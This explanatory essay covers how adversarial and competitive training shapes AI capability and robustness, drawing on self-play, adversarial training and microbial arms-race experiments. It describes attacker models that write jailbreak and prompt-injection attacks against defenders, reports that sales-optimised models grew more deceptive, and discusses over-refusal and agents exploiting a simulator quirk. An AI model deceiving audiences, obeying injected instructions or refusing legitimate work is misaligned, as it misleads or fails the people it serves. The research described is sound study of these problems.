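# How adversarial and competitive pressure in training affects the capabilities and robustness of AI systems

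## What is adversarial selection pressure in training?

Adversarial selection pressure arises when training keeps or reinforces an AI system according to how well it does against something optimised to defeat it. The adversary may be another copy of the system, a program that searches for inputs on which the system fails, a second model that writes attacks, or a rival competing for the same customers. Go and chess programs reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. Engineers harden image classifiers by training them on pictures altered to fool them, and AI companies now train language models against other language models that try to break them. Developers apply this pressure to make systems more skilled and harder to defeat, but achieving one does not guarantee the other.

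### Training as selection

Selection needs variation and a rule that ties success to what comes next. In evolution, fitter variants leave more copies. In gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, a program calculates how the error would change with each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and moves them all a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Reinforcement learning starts from trial and error. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward over time. Actions that were rewarded become more likely, without anyone having to show the agent the right answer. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal description.

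Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in language-model training, selects among a model's answers to the same prompt. The model writes several answers, and a scorer grades them. Each answer's weight in the update is its grade minus the group's mean grade, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the update makes the successful answer more probable and the failures less probable. If all four earn the same grade, every weight is zero because no answer did better than another. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) let such groups contribute nothing to the update.

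In some cases the resemblance to evolution is exact. Suppose a model uses behaviour $i$ with probability $w_i$ and earns $r_i$ from it, while its average earnings are $\bar R$. The replicator equation of evolutionary game theory gives the rate at which each share changes:

$$\dot w_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarises the replicator equation as "grow what is above average" and treats it as the limit of a policy update as its steps shrink towards zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same equation from natural gradient ascent, a variant of gradient training that measures its steps by how far the model's probabilities move. Ordinary gradient ascent gives a distorted version, in which the push a behaviour receives is scaled by its current share. A good behaviour that the model shows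 one time in a hundred therefore spreads much more slowly than it would under the replicator equation, which matters if the behaviour worth learning is a rare defence.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms with one formula, $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The term $f$ is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters $\theta$, $M$ rescales the step, $b$ covers extras such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. In a biological population, $M$ is the observed variation and covariation of traits, so a population cannot move in a direction in which its members do not differ. Frank says the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore does not justify predicting that a network will reach the same outcome as a species.

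Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) report a narrower result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They add small random changes to all the weights of a single network and accept or reject each change according to its effect on the error. As the changes shrink, this procedure becomes gradient descent plus random noise. The equivalence holds only for this simplest scheme, not for evolving populations whose members exchange information or for mutations to a network's wiring.

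In practice, selection on a population and gradient training differ mostly in what they keep. A population can hold several solutions to the same problem at once, including a rare one that is not currently useful. Gradient training normally updates one set of parameters, so an old skill survives only if the parameters still encode it or someone saved an earlier copy of them.

They can also favour different solutions. Evolution strategies score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move the network towards the better ones. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this maximises the average score of the copies, not the score of the unperturbed network. On a ring-shaped test landscape with a zero-score hole in the middle, widely spread copies settled with their centre in the hole, because most of them then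 sat on the high ground around it. The same tendency favours networks that tolerate random changes to their weights, but this kind of robustness is not evidence that they would withstand an opponent who chooses their inputs.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies of the model per step. The method had long seemed impractical for large models. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. The experiment had no adversary, so it provides evidence about how selection works but not about what competition adds.

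Evolution and reinforcement learning both act directly on behaviour, and only indirectly on whatever produces it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes this as a "behavioral selection model", in which training favours cognitive patterns, including motivations, that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Two systems with identical records against one opponent may have relied on different cognitive patterns, and may behave differently against the next opponent.

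### Three objectives and ten opponents

Write $u(\theta,o)$ for the score that a system with parameters $\theta$ earns against $o$, which may be a test question, an altered image or an opponent. Ordinary training seeks the best average over a fixed distribution $D$ of such cases:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,[\,u(\theta,o)\,]$$

Worst-case training (min-max, in the usual shorthand) replaces the average with the most damaging member of a set $S$ of permitted cases:

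$$\max_\theta\ \min_{o\in S}\ u(\theta,o)$$

Training against rivals that are learning too looks like the first formula, except that the distribution now carries a time index and shifts in response to the system:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim q_t}\,[\,u(\theta,o)\,],\qquad q_{t+1}\ \text{depends on}\ \theta_t$$

Real methods mix worst-case and average objectives. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) minimise $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$, where $L$ is the error on image $x$ with correct label $y$. This takes the worst case over the change $\delta$ to each image, then averages over images.

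Under the third objective, a population's average score cannot show whether its members have improved. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe self-play as a sequence of objectives with no single target fixed in advance. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a population that plays only itself has an average score of zero at every stage, however strong its members become. Measuring their improvement requires a benchmark from outside the population.

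An invented example shows how the three differ. Policy A wins 98% of its games against nine opponents and 5% against a tenth. Policy B wins 80% against all ten.

| What the training rule looks at | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate over the ten opponents | 88.7% | 80% |
| Win rate against the worst opponent | 5% | 80% |
| Mean win rate after one round of selection among the opponents | 19.8% | 80% |

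Selection on the mean keeps A, and selection on the worst case keeps B. For the third row, suppose the opponents multiply in proportion to how often they beat the policy they face, with no draws. Against B, every opponent wins 20% of its games, so the pool doesn't change. Against A, the tenth opponent wins 95% of its games and the others win 2%, so the tenth opponent's share of the pool jumps from 10% to 84% in a single round. A's weakness had little effect on its average win rate when the pool was fixed, but now it affects most of A's games.

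B is not necessarily the better policy. If the tenth opponent never appears outside training, choosing B lowers the win rate by nearly nine points with no benefit.

### Four forms of pressure

In self-play, a system trains against itself, its earlier versions or its close relatives. Zhang and colleagues describe a general loop that trains a new policy against opponents drawn from a pool, adds the new policy to the pool, re-evaluates every member and updates how often each one serves as an opponent. Self-play is attractive because the opponent stays about as strong as the system. Under the Elo model, which chess uses to turn rating differences into winning chances, an even match gives a learning signal about 25 times as strong as a match that one side wins 99% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games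 where both sides see everything, such as chess, but in games with hidden information, such as poker, it can cycle between strategies and leave a policy that is easy to exploit.

Training on attacked inputs is usually called adversarial training. A program alters a training example so that the current model gets it wrong, then trains the model on the altered example with the correct label. Which attacks the model learns to withstand depends on the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and what counts as success. Mądry and colleagues allow every pixel to change by up to a small fixed amount, and a search program looks for the most harmful change within that limit. The search starts over for each image, using nothing from earlier searches, while the model it attacks keeps changing during training.

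In attacker-defender training of language models, the attacker also learns. It writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful or disobedient response, the defender answers, a judge scores the exchange, and the training program updates one or both. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two models and update them in alternation. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trained against a collection of defenders on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads to turn it against its user. Each scenario has its own threat model, in which the attacker might control an email body, a webpage banner or a tool's output. A defender that refuses every request would never lose to the attacker, so all three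 designs also reward it for doing legitimate work.

In competition for approval, several systems try to win over the same judge or audience. There is no attacker, and the systems affect one another only through the audience. Training reinforces whatever sways the audience, whether or not it is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for success in simulated sales, elections and social media. In the sales setting, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

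### What "intense" can mean

A developer can increase adversarial pressure in any of four ways. One is to make the adversary stronger, meaning better at finding failures under the same rules, for example by replacing a one-step attack on an image with a many-step search. By contrast, allowing larger changes to the image alters the threat model.

The adversary can also take up a larger share of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues define this share as a fraction $\alpha$ of each defender batch; harmless requests make up the rest. In the ten-opponent example, B's mean overtakes A's once the tenth opponent accounts for more than about 19% of the games, even though no opponent has become stronger.

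Variety is separate from both, since an attacker can succeed often with one trick. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender increasingly used a few stock themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Their self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by semantic similarity.

Finally, the adversary can adapt as the system changes, or it can be a fixed set of old attacks. Liu and colleagues test the effect of adaptation with two controls, a defender trained on fixed attack data and an attacker trained against a defender that never changes. But adaptation also made the attacks in their experiment more varied, so either the adaptation itself or the added variety could explain a better defender. Separating the two effects would require another control, a fixed set of attacks as varied as the adaptive ones.

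### Capability, robustness and generalisation

Capability is how well a system performs a task under ordinary conditions. Robustness is how much of that performance remains when somebody chooses inputs or opponents to make the system fail. Generalisation is performance on inputs, tasks, opponents or attacks that the system did not encounter in training. If the ten opponents represent ordinary play, policy A is more capable and policy B is more robust, but their records don't show how either would perform against an eleventh opponent.

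The three don't always improve together in real systems either. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the game's reward alone, the models became safe and rarely refused harmless requests, but the quality of their open-ended conversation could drop, so the team added ordinary fine-tuning to protect it. OpenAI warns that a model can also appear safer only because it refuses more or can do less.

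A fair test of capability compares two systems on ordinary work. Both start from the same model and receive the same amount of training, but only one trains with the adversary. For a language model, ordinary work includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure compliance with these requests separately from knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so that high scores in those areas can't obscure over-refusal.

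A test of robustness needs a stated threat model and an attacker free to optimise against the finished system. Replaying attacks that beat an earlier model shows only whether those attacks still work. The test also needs to define attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. With ten independent attempts per scenario, each with a 10% chance of success, the first rate is 10% and the second is about 65%.

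To test generalisation, the experimenter has to decide beforehand what to hold out, and then keep it out of both training and tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues test their attackers on three target models that were not used in training. OpenAI tests its GPT-5.6 Sol model against GPT-Red's attacks in environments held out from training, but GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for that model's training. A low failure rate in this test is therefore evidence of robustness in unfamiliar environments, but much weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attackers.

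## What do arms races in biology show?

Biologists can test how an adversary affects evolution by raising microbes from the same stock with and without one. Bacteria go through about 400 generations in four months, and experimenters can freeze the ancestral bacteria to compare with later generations. They can also stop one side of a contest from evolving by replacing it with fresh ancestral stock every two days.

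### The Red Queen and the Court Jester

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued from the fossil record that, within a group of similar organisms, old lineages are as likely to go extinct as young ones. This suggests that species don't steadily become better suited to their surroundings, since older lineages would then be safer. He proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other evolving species, so when one species improves, its neighbours are worse off until they catch up. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. On this view, species keep adapting but never gain a lasting advantage, just as self-play never raises a population's average score.

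Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described the process in more detail in 1979. In an arms race, better predators select for better defences in their prey, which in turn select for better predators. Both sides can end up far faster than their ancestors while the share of successful hunts stays the same. Dawkins and Krebs also pointed out that the stakes can differ. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, whereas a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits.

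Other biologists attribute more of major evolutionary change to the physical environment. Anthony Barnosky named this view the Court Jester hypothesis in 1999. It holds that such change follows climate shifts, moving continents and asteroid impacts, which alter living conditions at times unrelated to how organisms interact. Barnosky allowed that the two hypotheses might both be true, at different scales. Laboratory arms races can show the effects of an evolving enemy when everything else stays the same, but they can't settle the dispute because experimenters deliberately hold the physical environment constant.

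### A virus against a moving target

In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010) studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 (a phage is a virus that infects bacteria). They started twelve populations from genetically identical stocks. In six, bacteria and phage evolved together. In the other six, the team moved only the phage to fresh ancestral bacteria every 48 hours, so only the phage could evolve.

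After twelve transfers, the coevolving phage were about twice as genetically distant from their ancestor as the phage that faced unchanging bacteria (22.7 against 11.1 on the team's distance measure). They carried mutations at 52.8 sites on average, compared with 37.5 in the other group. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports a similar result for another phage, Qβ, and its host *Escherichia coli*.

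The extra genetic change in the coevolving phage seems to be adaptation rather than chance drift, which can also cause rapid change in small populations. Phage numbers did not differ significantly between Paterson's two treatments, and the extra change fell mainly in four genes that probably help the phage attach to bacteria. The phage that had evolved against unchanging bacteria could not infect any of the bacteria from the coevolving populations.

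Coevolution also made the outcome less predictable. Differences between populations accounted for 45% of the genetic variation among coevolving phage, but only 6% among phage that did not coevolve. Phage from different coevolving populations could infect different sets of bacteria.

Meyer and colleagues reported a case in 2012 in which an arms race produced a new ability. Phage lambda normally enters *E. coli* through LamB, a protein on the cell's outer membrane. When the two evolve together, the bacteria evolve to produce less LamB, and in about a quarter of the populations the phage then evolves a way in through a different protein, OmpF. The switch takes four mutations. According to The New York Times (2012), Meyer put the odds of all four arising at once at roughly one in a thousand trillion trillion, so the phage must have reached OmpF by steps that were useful for other reasons.

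To identify those steps, Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, engineered hundreds of lambda variants with different combinations of ten mutations and measured how well each grew on the original bacteria and on resistant ones. They also reconstructed the history of one population that had made the switch. Its first mutation helped the phage only while the bacteria were susceptible, and its second helped only once the bacteria had become resistant.

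The team then reran the contest from different starting points. With the original bacteria, 3 of 12 phage populations evolved the new way into the cell. With bacteria that were resistant from the start, none of 12 did. That difference could easily be luck, but if the usual rate is one in four, the probability of twelve failures in a row is only about 3%. When the phage began one or two mutations short of the new ability, 16 of 24 populations acquired it even though the bacteria were resistant. Resistance therefore seems to have blocked the new ability only when the phage started further from it.

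The two sides may not have to evolve in response to each other. In Gupta and colleagues' computer simulations, the phage adapted to the original bacteria for a time chosen by the experimenters, and then to the resistant bacteria. All nine schedules produced the new ability more often than either host alone, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. However, the team had to estimate the growth of many variants from that of their neighbours, especially on resistant bacteria. The results suggest that the phage may need its challenges in a particular order, which coevolution provides but a designer could too.

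### Hard problems in Avida

Avida is a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. It allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can replay one side's evolution exactly. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), host programs earned resources by computing any of nine logic functions. A parasite program could infect a host if they had at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. The team measured a function's difficulty by the number of basic logic operations it needs, from one to five. Hosts earned no more for hard functions than for easy ones.

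The hardest function, EQU, needs a program of nearly 20 precisely interacting instructions. It evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

An escalating race does not by itself explain this result, because a host that computes a hard function is still open to any parasite that computes the same one. Hosts and parasites could in principle have alternated between two easy functions forever. They did not, because the parasites accumulated functions, which Zaman and colleagues call the parasites' "memory". Many parasites could perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so a host that went back to an old function was likely to meet a parasite that could still exploit it. Hosts could still escape by using functions that no common parasite could perform, but those were usually harder. Zaman and colleagues tested this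 explanation by changing what the parasites could do.

| Parasites | Host complexity compared with no parasites | Compared with coevolving parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolving throughout | Much higher | |
| Removed halfway | Higher | Lower |
| Fixed at their mid-experiment mixture | Higher | Lower |
| Replayed from an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Higher | Lower |
| A single host and a single parasite kept at each step | No detectable difference | Lower |

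A varied but fixed set of enemies therefore gave part of the benefit, and enemies that responded to the hosts gave more. The replay comparison is the weaker evidence for this, because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replayed populations and then faced no pressure from them. The fixed mixture is better evidence, because its parasites died out in only 3 of 49 populations and the hosts still became less complex than those facing parasites that responded to them. When the team kept only one host and one parasite at each step, fifty rounds of defence and counter-defence left the hosts no more complex than if they had never met a parasite.

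The coevolved hosts could do harder computations than hosts that had evolved alone, but most of them performed only one function. They received no extra reward for its difficulty, and a harder function can slow a program's copying. Complexity helped them avoid parasites, and it fell when the team removed the parasites, though not all the way. In another set of runs, the hosts started out able to perform EQU. At first they switched to easier functions to escape the parasites, and their complexity dropped until the parasites caught up. The coevolved hosts also gained the ability to change quickly, because mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in their genomes as in those of hosts that had evolved alone.

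Populations can also evolve EQU without parasites if the experimenter knows which intermediate steps to reward. In an earlier Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler functions as well as EQU, with larger rewards for harder functions, and 23 of their 50 populations evolved EQU without any parasites. That number can't be compared directly with the 17 in Zaman and colleagues' experiment, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. Zaman and colleagues' parasites, however, led populations to EQU without anyone specifying the intermediate steps.

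### What resistance costs

Phage attach to structures on the surface of a bacterium that the cell uses for other purposes, so changing those structures to keep phage out can impair their normal function. *Resistance Development to Bacteriophages Occurring during Bacteriophage Therapy* reports that a mutation in LamB protects *E. coli* from phage lambda but also alters its uptake of the sugar maltose. This is a disadvantage when maltose is scarce.

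Scanlan, Hall and colleagues, in *Coevolution with bacteriophages drives genome-wide host evolution* (2015), found a less obvious cost. They used the same bacterium and phage as Paterson and colleagues but studied the bacteria, with six populations evolving alongside the phage and six evolving alone for about 400 generations. They then removed the phage and had one bacterium from each population compete against a marked strain of the ancestor. Their measure of fitness compares the growth of the two competitors from a starting density $N_0$ to a final density $N_f$:

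$$W=\frac{\ln(N_f/N_0)_{\text{evolved}}}{\ln(N_f/N_0)_{\text{ancestor}}}$$

The bacteria that had evolved alone were about 25% fitter than the ancestor, meaning that they doubled about five times in the time the ancestor took to double four times. The bacteria that had evolved with phage were no fitter than the ancestor, even though they had lived in the same broth for just as long and acquired about ten times as many protein-changing mutations as the bacteria that had evolved alone.

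One possible reason is that the coevolving bacteria had less opportunity to improve their growth, because phage kept their numbers down or because resistance mutations crowded out the others. To test this, the team took the six fast-growing bacteria, which already had the growth mutations, and exposed them to phage for 70 generations. If lack of opportunity had been the problem, these bacteria should have kept their advantage. Instead they lost it, and were no fitter than ancestral bacteria exposed to phage for the same time.

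Scanlan and colleagues concluded that the growth mutations no longer help once a cell is resistant. Resistance may limit the intake of nutrients, so that other improvements to growth have little effect. They acknowledge that proof would require building cells with both kinds of mutation, which they did not do. Removing the phage for 70 generations did not change the fitness of the resistant bacteria.

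In this system, the bacteria that had become better at growing remained susceptible to the phage, and evolving resistance to the phage limited how much bacteria improved at growing.

How much resistance harms bacteria depends on the mutation and the environment. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* describes two ways in which *E. coli* becomes resistant to lambda. Blocking the phage's passage into the cell is relatively harmful to the bacterium, whereas reducing production of LamB can even benefit it slightly. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* notes that resistance harms *P. fluorescens* less in richer growth conditions, where the bacteria also evolve resistance to a broader range of phage.

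Enemies might also help a population adapt to its physical surroundings. *Phage-induced diversification improves host evolvability* (Williams, 2013) analyses a mathematical model in which phage suppress whichever strain of bacteria is most common, so the fastest grower can't displace the rest. When conditions change, the population is more likely to contain a strain that already suits them. The population can benefit in this way even if resistance makes every strain less fit in other ways. Scanlan and colleagues kept conditions constant, so such variety had little chance to help in their experiment.

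### Escalating and fluctuating selection

An arms race builds up resistance when each new defence also works against earlier enemies. Suppose five types of phage appear one after another, and each new type of bacterium resists the latest phage as well as all the earlier ones. Each new type of bacterium sweeps through the population and resists a wider range of phages than the last, so after five rounds the most common bacterium resists all five. Biologists call this escalating selection, or arms-race dynamics.

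Now suppose that each phage can infect only the one type of bacterium that matches it. When bacterium 1 is common, phage 1 multiplies and bacterium 1 declines. Bacterium 2 takes over until phage 2 catches up. By then phage 1 has become rare for lack of hosts, so bacterium 1 can return. This cycle is called fluctuating selection. Each bacterium resists four of the five phage at the start and still resists four after a thousand rounds. The bacteria keep evolving, but resistance doesn't accumulate because every gain against one phage comes with renewed exposure to another.

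A snapshot may not distinguish escalating resistance from fluctuating resistance, because in both cases bacteria are under attack and new types are spreading. *Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* reports results from a time-shift experiment, which can distinguish them by testing bacteria against phage from the past, present and future of the same population. If resistance is escalating, bacteria do best against past phage and worst against future phage, and a steeper decline means a faster arms race. If resistance is fluctuating, there is no steady trend, and bacteria may be vulnerable to a phage that their ancestors resisted.

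The arms race between the bacterium *P. fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 begins with escalation. Bacteria keep their resistance to earlier phage, and phage keep their ability to infect earlier bacteria. But Scanlan and colleagues note that broad resistance slows growth, which can turn the race into fluctuation. Bacteria that resist only the current phage can then outgrow those that also resist earlier ones. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review, suggests that fluctuation may be the more sustainable pattern over long periods.

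Arms races can also stop. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early laboratory work with *E. coli*, coevolution lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new defence followed by a phage that overcomes it. It ended when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect. One side often has more room to improve than the other. In *P. fluorescens*, a single mutation can give broad resistance, while the phage may need several mutations to infect a highly resistant bacterium.

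Even escalating resistance generalises only within limits. Scanlan and colleagues tested their bacteria against 180 phage drawn from all six coevolving populations at three time points. They found extensive though variable resistance, including to phage from populations the bacteria had never met. But all 180 phage descended from the same ancestral phage a few months earlier, so the experiment gives no reason to expect resistance to an unrelated virus that attaches to a different part of the cell.

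### Did competition make humans intelligent?

People who expect competition to produce general intelligence often point to humans. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that once our ancestors had partly mastered predators and other natural hazards, their most dangerous opponents were other humans. In his account, each gain in cunning meant that everyone else needed more of it, and this race could continue for as long as brains could grow.

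Human evolution cannot be rerun without competition, so González-Forero and Gardner modelled it mathematically in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy. In the model, a growing individual divides its energy between its brain, its reproductive tissue and the rest of its body. The brain acquires skills, which the individual uses to solve problems and so obtain more energy. The problems are of four kinds: an individual against nature, a group cooperating against nature, one individual against another, and one group against another. For each mixture of problems, the model predicts the size of the adult brain and body.

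In the model, a mixture of 60% ecological problems, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups produced human-sized brains and bodies. Competition between individuals contributed nothing. Ecological problems drove the growth of the brain, while cooperation tended to hold it back because individuals could rely on the skills of others.

This is evidence against the claim that rivalry between individuals was the main cause, but it doesn't disprove that claim. González-Forero and Gardner inferred the percentages from how well their model's output matched living humans, and the match depends on assumptions about how brain tissue turns into skill and skill into energy. Different assumptions could produce different percentages. Brain size is also an imperfect measure of intelligence, and competition could have changed what brains do without making them larger. Still, human intelligence is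 a disputed example of what an arms race can produce, and the best-known attempt to separate the causes attributes the smallest share to competition.

### What carries over to trained systems

The Avida result is the most suggestive for AI training because it depended on having populations of hosts and parasites. Training one model against one current attacker more closely resembles the treatment that kept a single host and a single parasite. Nothing in that setup keeps old attacks in circulation, so training may not penalise the model for losing its defences against them. Developers can restore that pressure by keeping earlier opponents in a pool. The analogy is limited, because one large network can encode many attacks or defences at once, whereas each Avida program was tiny.

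Heredity also works differently in bacteria and neural networks. A bacterium's mutations arise regardless of whether they would help it, and a population under attack may need a great many of them. Five of Scanlan and colleagues' six coevolved bacteria mutated at least ten times as fast as their ancestor, and most of the resulting mutations had no obvious connection to resistance. Gradient training does not depend on chance mutations, so we can't use the doubling of genetic change that Paterson found to estimate how much faster a network would learn. Developers can also restore a saved copy of a network when a defence turns out badly, which a wild population cannot do.

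Bacteria lose fitness when they evolve resistance because phage attach to parts that the cell needs. A similar trade-off is worth looking for in neural networks, whose parameters also serve many purposes at once. Image classifiers can lose ordinary accuracy through adversarial training, but the size of that loss has to come from experiments on classifiers, not from the 25% that Scanlan and colleagues found in bacteria. Their method of comparison is more transferable than that figure. The coevolved bacteria grew as well as their ancestor, so a before-and-after comparison would have found no loss. The loss appeared only in comparison with bacteria that had spent the same 400 generations without phage. Likewise, a developer who checks that a model scores as well after adversarial training as before may miss what the model would have learned from ordinary training with the same computing time.

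The largest difference between biological arms races and AI training is that nobody chooses what natural selection favors. A bacterium killed by phage can't reproduce, however fast it would have grown, so selection favors resistance at the expense of growth whenever phage are the greater danger. A developer can reward ordinary work alongside resistance, set the penalty each side receives for losing, and introduce harder opponents only when the system is ready for them. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the bacteria determined when the phage faced harder opponents, and in most populations the timing was wrong for the phage.

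## Does competition make trained systems more capable?

Training against an opponent that keeps improving has produced some of the strongest game-playing programs, so competition can make a system better at the contest it trains on. The evidence that it makes a system better at other tasks is weaker. Most studies that report such a benefit lack a control that would separate the effect of competition from the effects of more data, more computing time or well-chosen practice.

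### An opponent that keeps pace

Self-play reduces the timing problem that Gupta and colleagues' phage faced, because the opponent improves only when the learner does. A model and its copy are equally good at a game, so each wins about half the time, and the result depends on which of them happened to choose better moves. The training program makes the winner's moves more probable. The copy receives the same update, so those moves soon stop giving an advantage, and the model has to find others that beat them. Each improvement makes the next game a little harder without anyone designing a harder task.

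A fixed opponent can't adjust to the skill of the model training against it. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on simple games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The model won none of its games after 16 training steps, so it had no wins to learn from at the start. Its win rate rose to 37.5% after 128 steps and 62.5% after 384. When the model trained against itself instead, its win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier was between 50.9% and 52.3% at all three points.

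Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) make a further argument for self-play in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Training a system to do something complicated normally requires somebody to build a complicated environment, but in a contest, most of the complexity comes from the other player. Beating a good Go player is complicated, for example, even though the rules of Go are very simple.

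### From sorting networks to hide-and-seek

In an early test from evolutionary computation, *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps for putting a list in order. Each step compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For lists of 16 items, the shortest known network had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

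Hillis bred populations of 65,536 sorting networks and scored each one on a random sample of lists. The best network he obtained this way had 65 steps. After a few generations, nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer showed which networks were better, and the population settled on a few mediocre designs. He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the neighbouring network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the record low of 60.

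The measure of success is sound, because a sorting network either works or doesn't, regardless of the opponents it evolved against. The comparison between evolving with and without parasites is less convincing, because Hillis gives only the best result from each method and ran the version with parasites for tens of thousands of generations, but the version without them for at most 5,000. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without letting them evolve, but left out those results because the evolving tests were more interesting. The omitted results would have shown whether the networks needed an adversary or only a changing set of tests.

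Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to simulated bodies, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", which competed at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and two kinds of race. The winner generally received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Agents learned moves that the team had not directly rewarded, such as ducking under a blocker's arms, charging, and stepping aside at the edge of the ring so that a charging opponent fell out.

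It did have to design part of the curriculum, however. A humanoid that can't stand up will practically never win by accident, so for the first 10–15% of training the team also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward. The reward at time $t$ was

$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ is the reward for basic skills, $R$ is the result of the contest, which arrives only at the final step $T$, and $\alpha_t$ falls steadily to zero. Agents that kept receiving the reward for basic skills throughout training lost to agents that had moved on to the contest alone. The sumo wrestlers among them merely stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. In the penalty contest, agents failed to learn to kick if the ball and the players started in widely varying positions, so the team increased the variation gradually.

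Training against a mix of recent and older versions of an opponent can work better than always training against the latest, most evenly matched one. Humanoid wrestlers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won only 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against versions from the more recent half of the training history won 63%. One reason to keep older opponents is that a system can otherwise forget how to beat them.

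Bansal and colleagues also tested whether wrestling skill was useful elsewhere. They put a trained wrestler in an empty arena and pushed it with simulated wind. At the weakest force they tried, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk by itself. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95 steps. The wrestler's advantage may have come from practice at staying upright while being pushed, which the walker lacked, rather than from competition itself. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent that trained alone against random shoves.

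The most famous success of self-play is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with random moves and the rules of the game, and after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. This is strong evidence of skill at chess because Stockfish had played no part in AlphaZero's training. AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results don't show that learning one game helps with another.

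OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker and colleagues published in 2019, is known for the strategies its agents invented. In an arena with movable boxes and ramps, hiders earned points when all of them were out of sight, and seekers earned points when they could see a hider. The hiders first learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers then learned to climb over the barricades with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor, using a quirk of the simulator that the team had not anticipated. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes as well.

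Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks that tested memory and the handling of objects. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had explored the same world in search of novelty. This was a better test than the wind experiment because the novelty-seeking agents also had experience of the world but had gained it without a rival. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended up better than both comparison groups on three tasks, but had no such advantage on the other two. The team suspected that the benefit was inconsistent because the skills the agents had learned in the game, such as using ramps and boxes, were too entangled with one another to adapt easily to new tasks.

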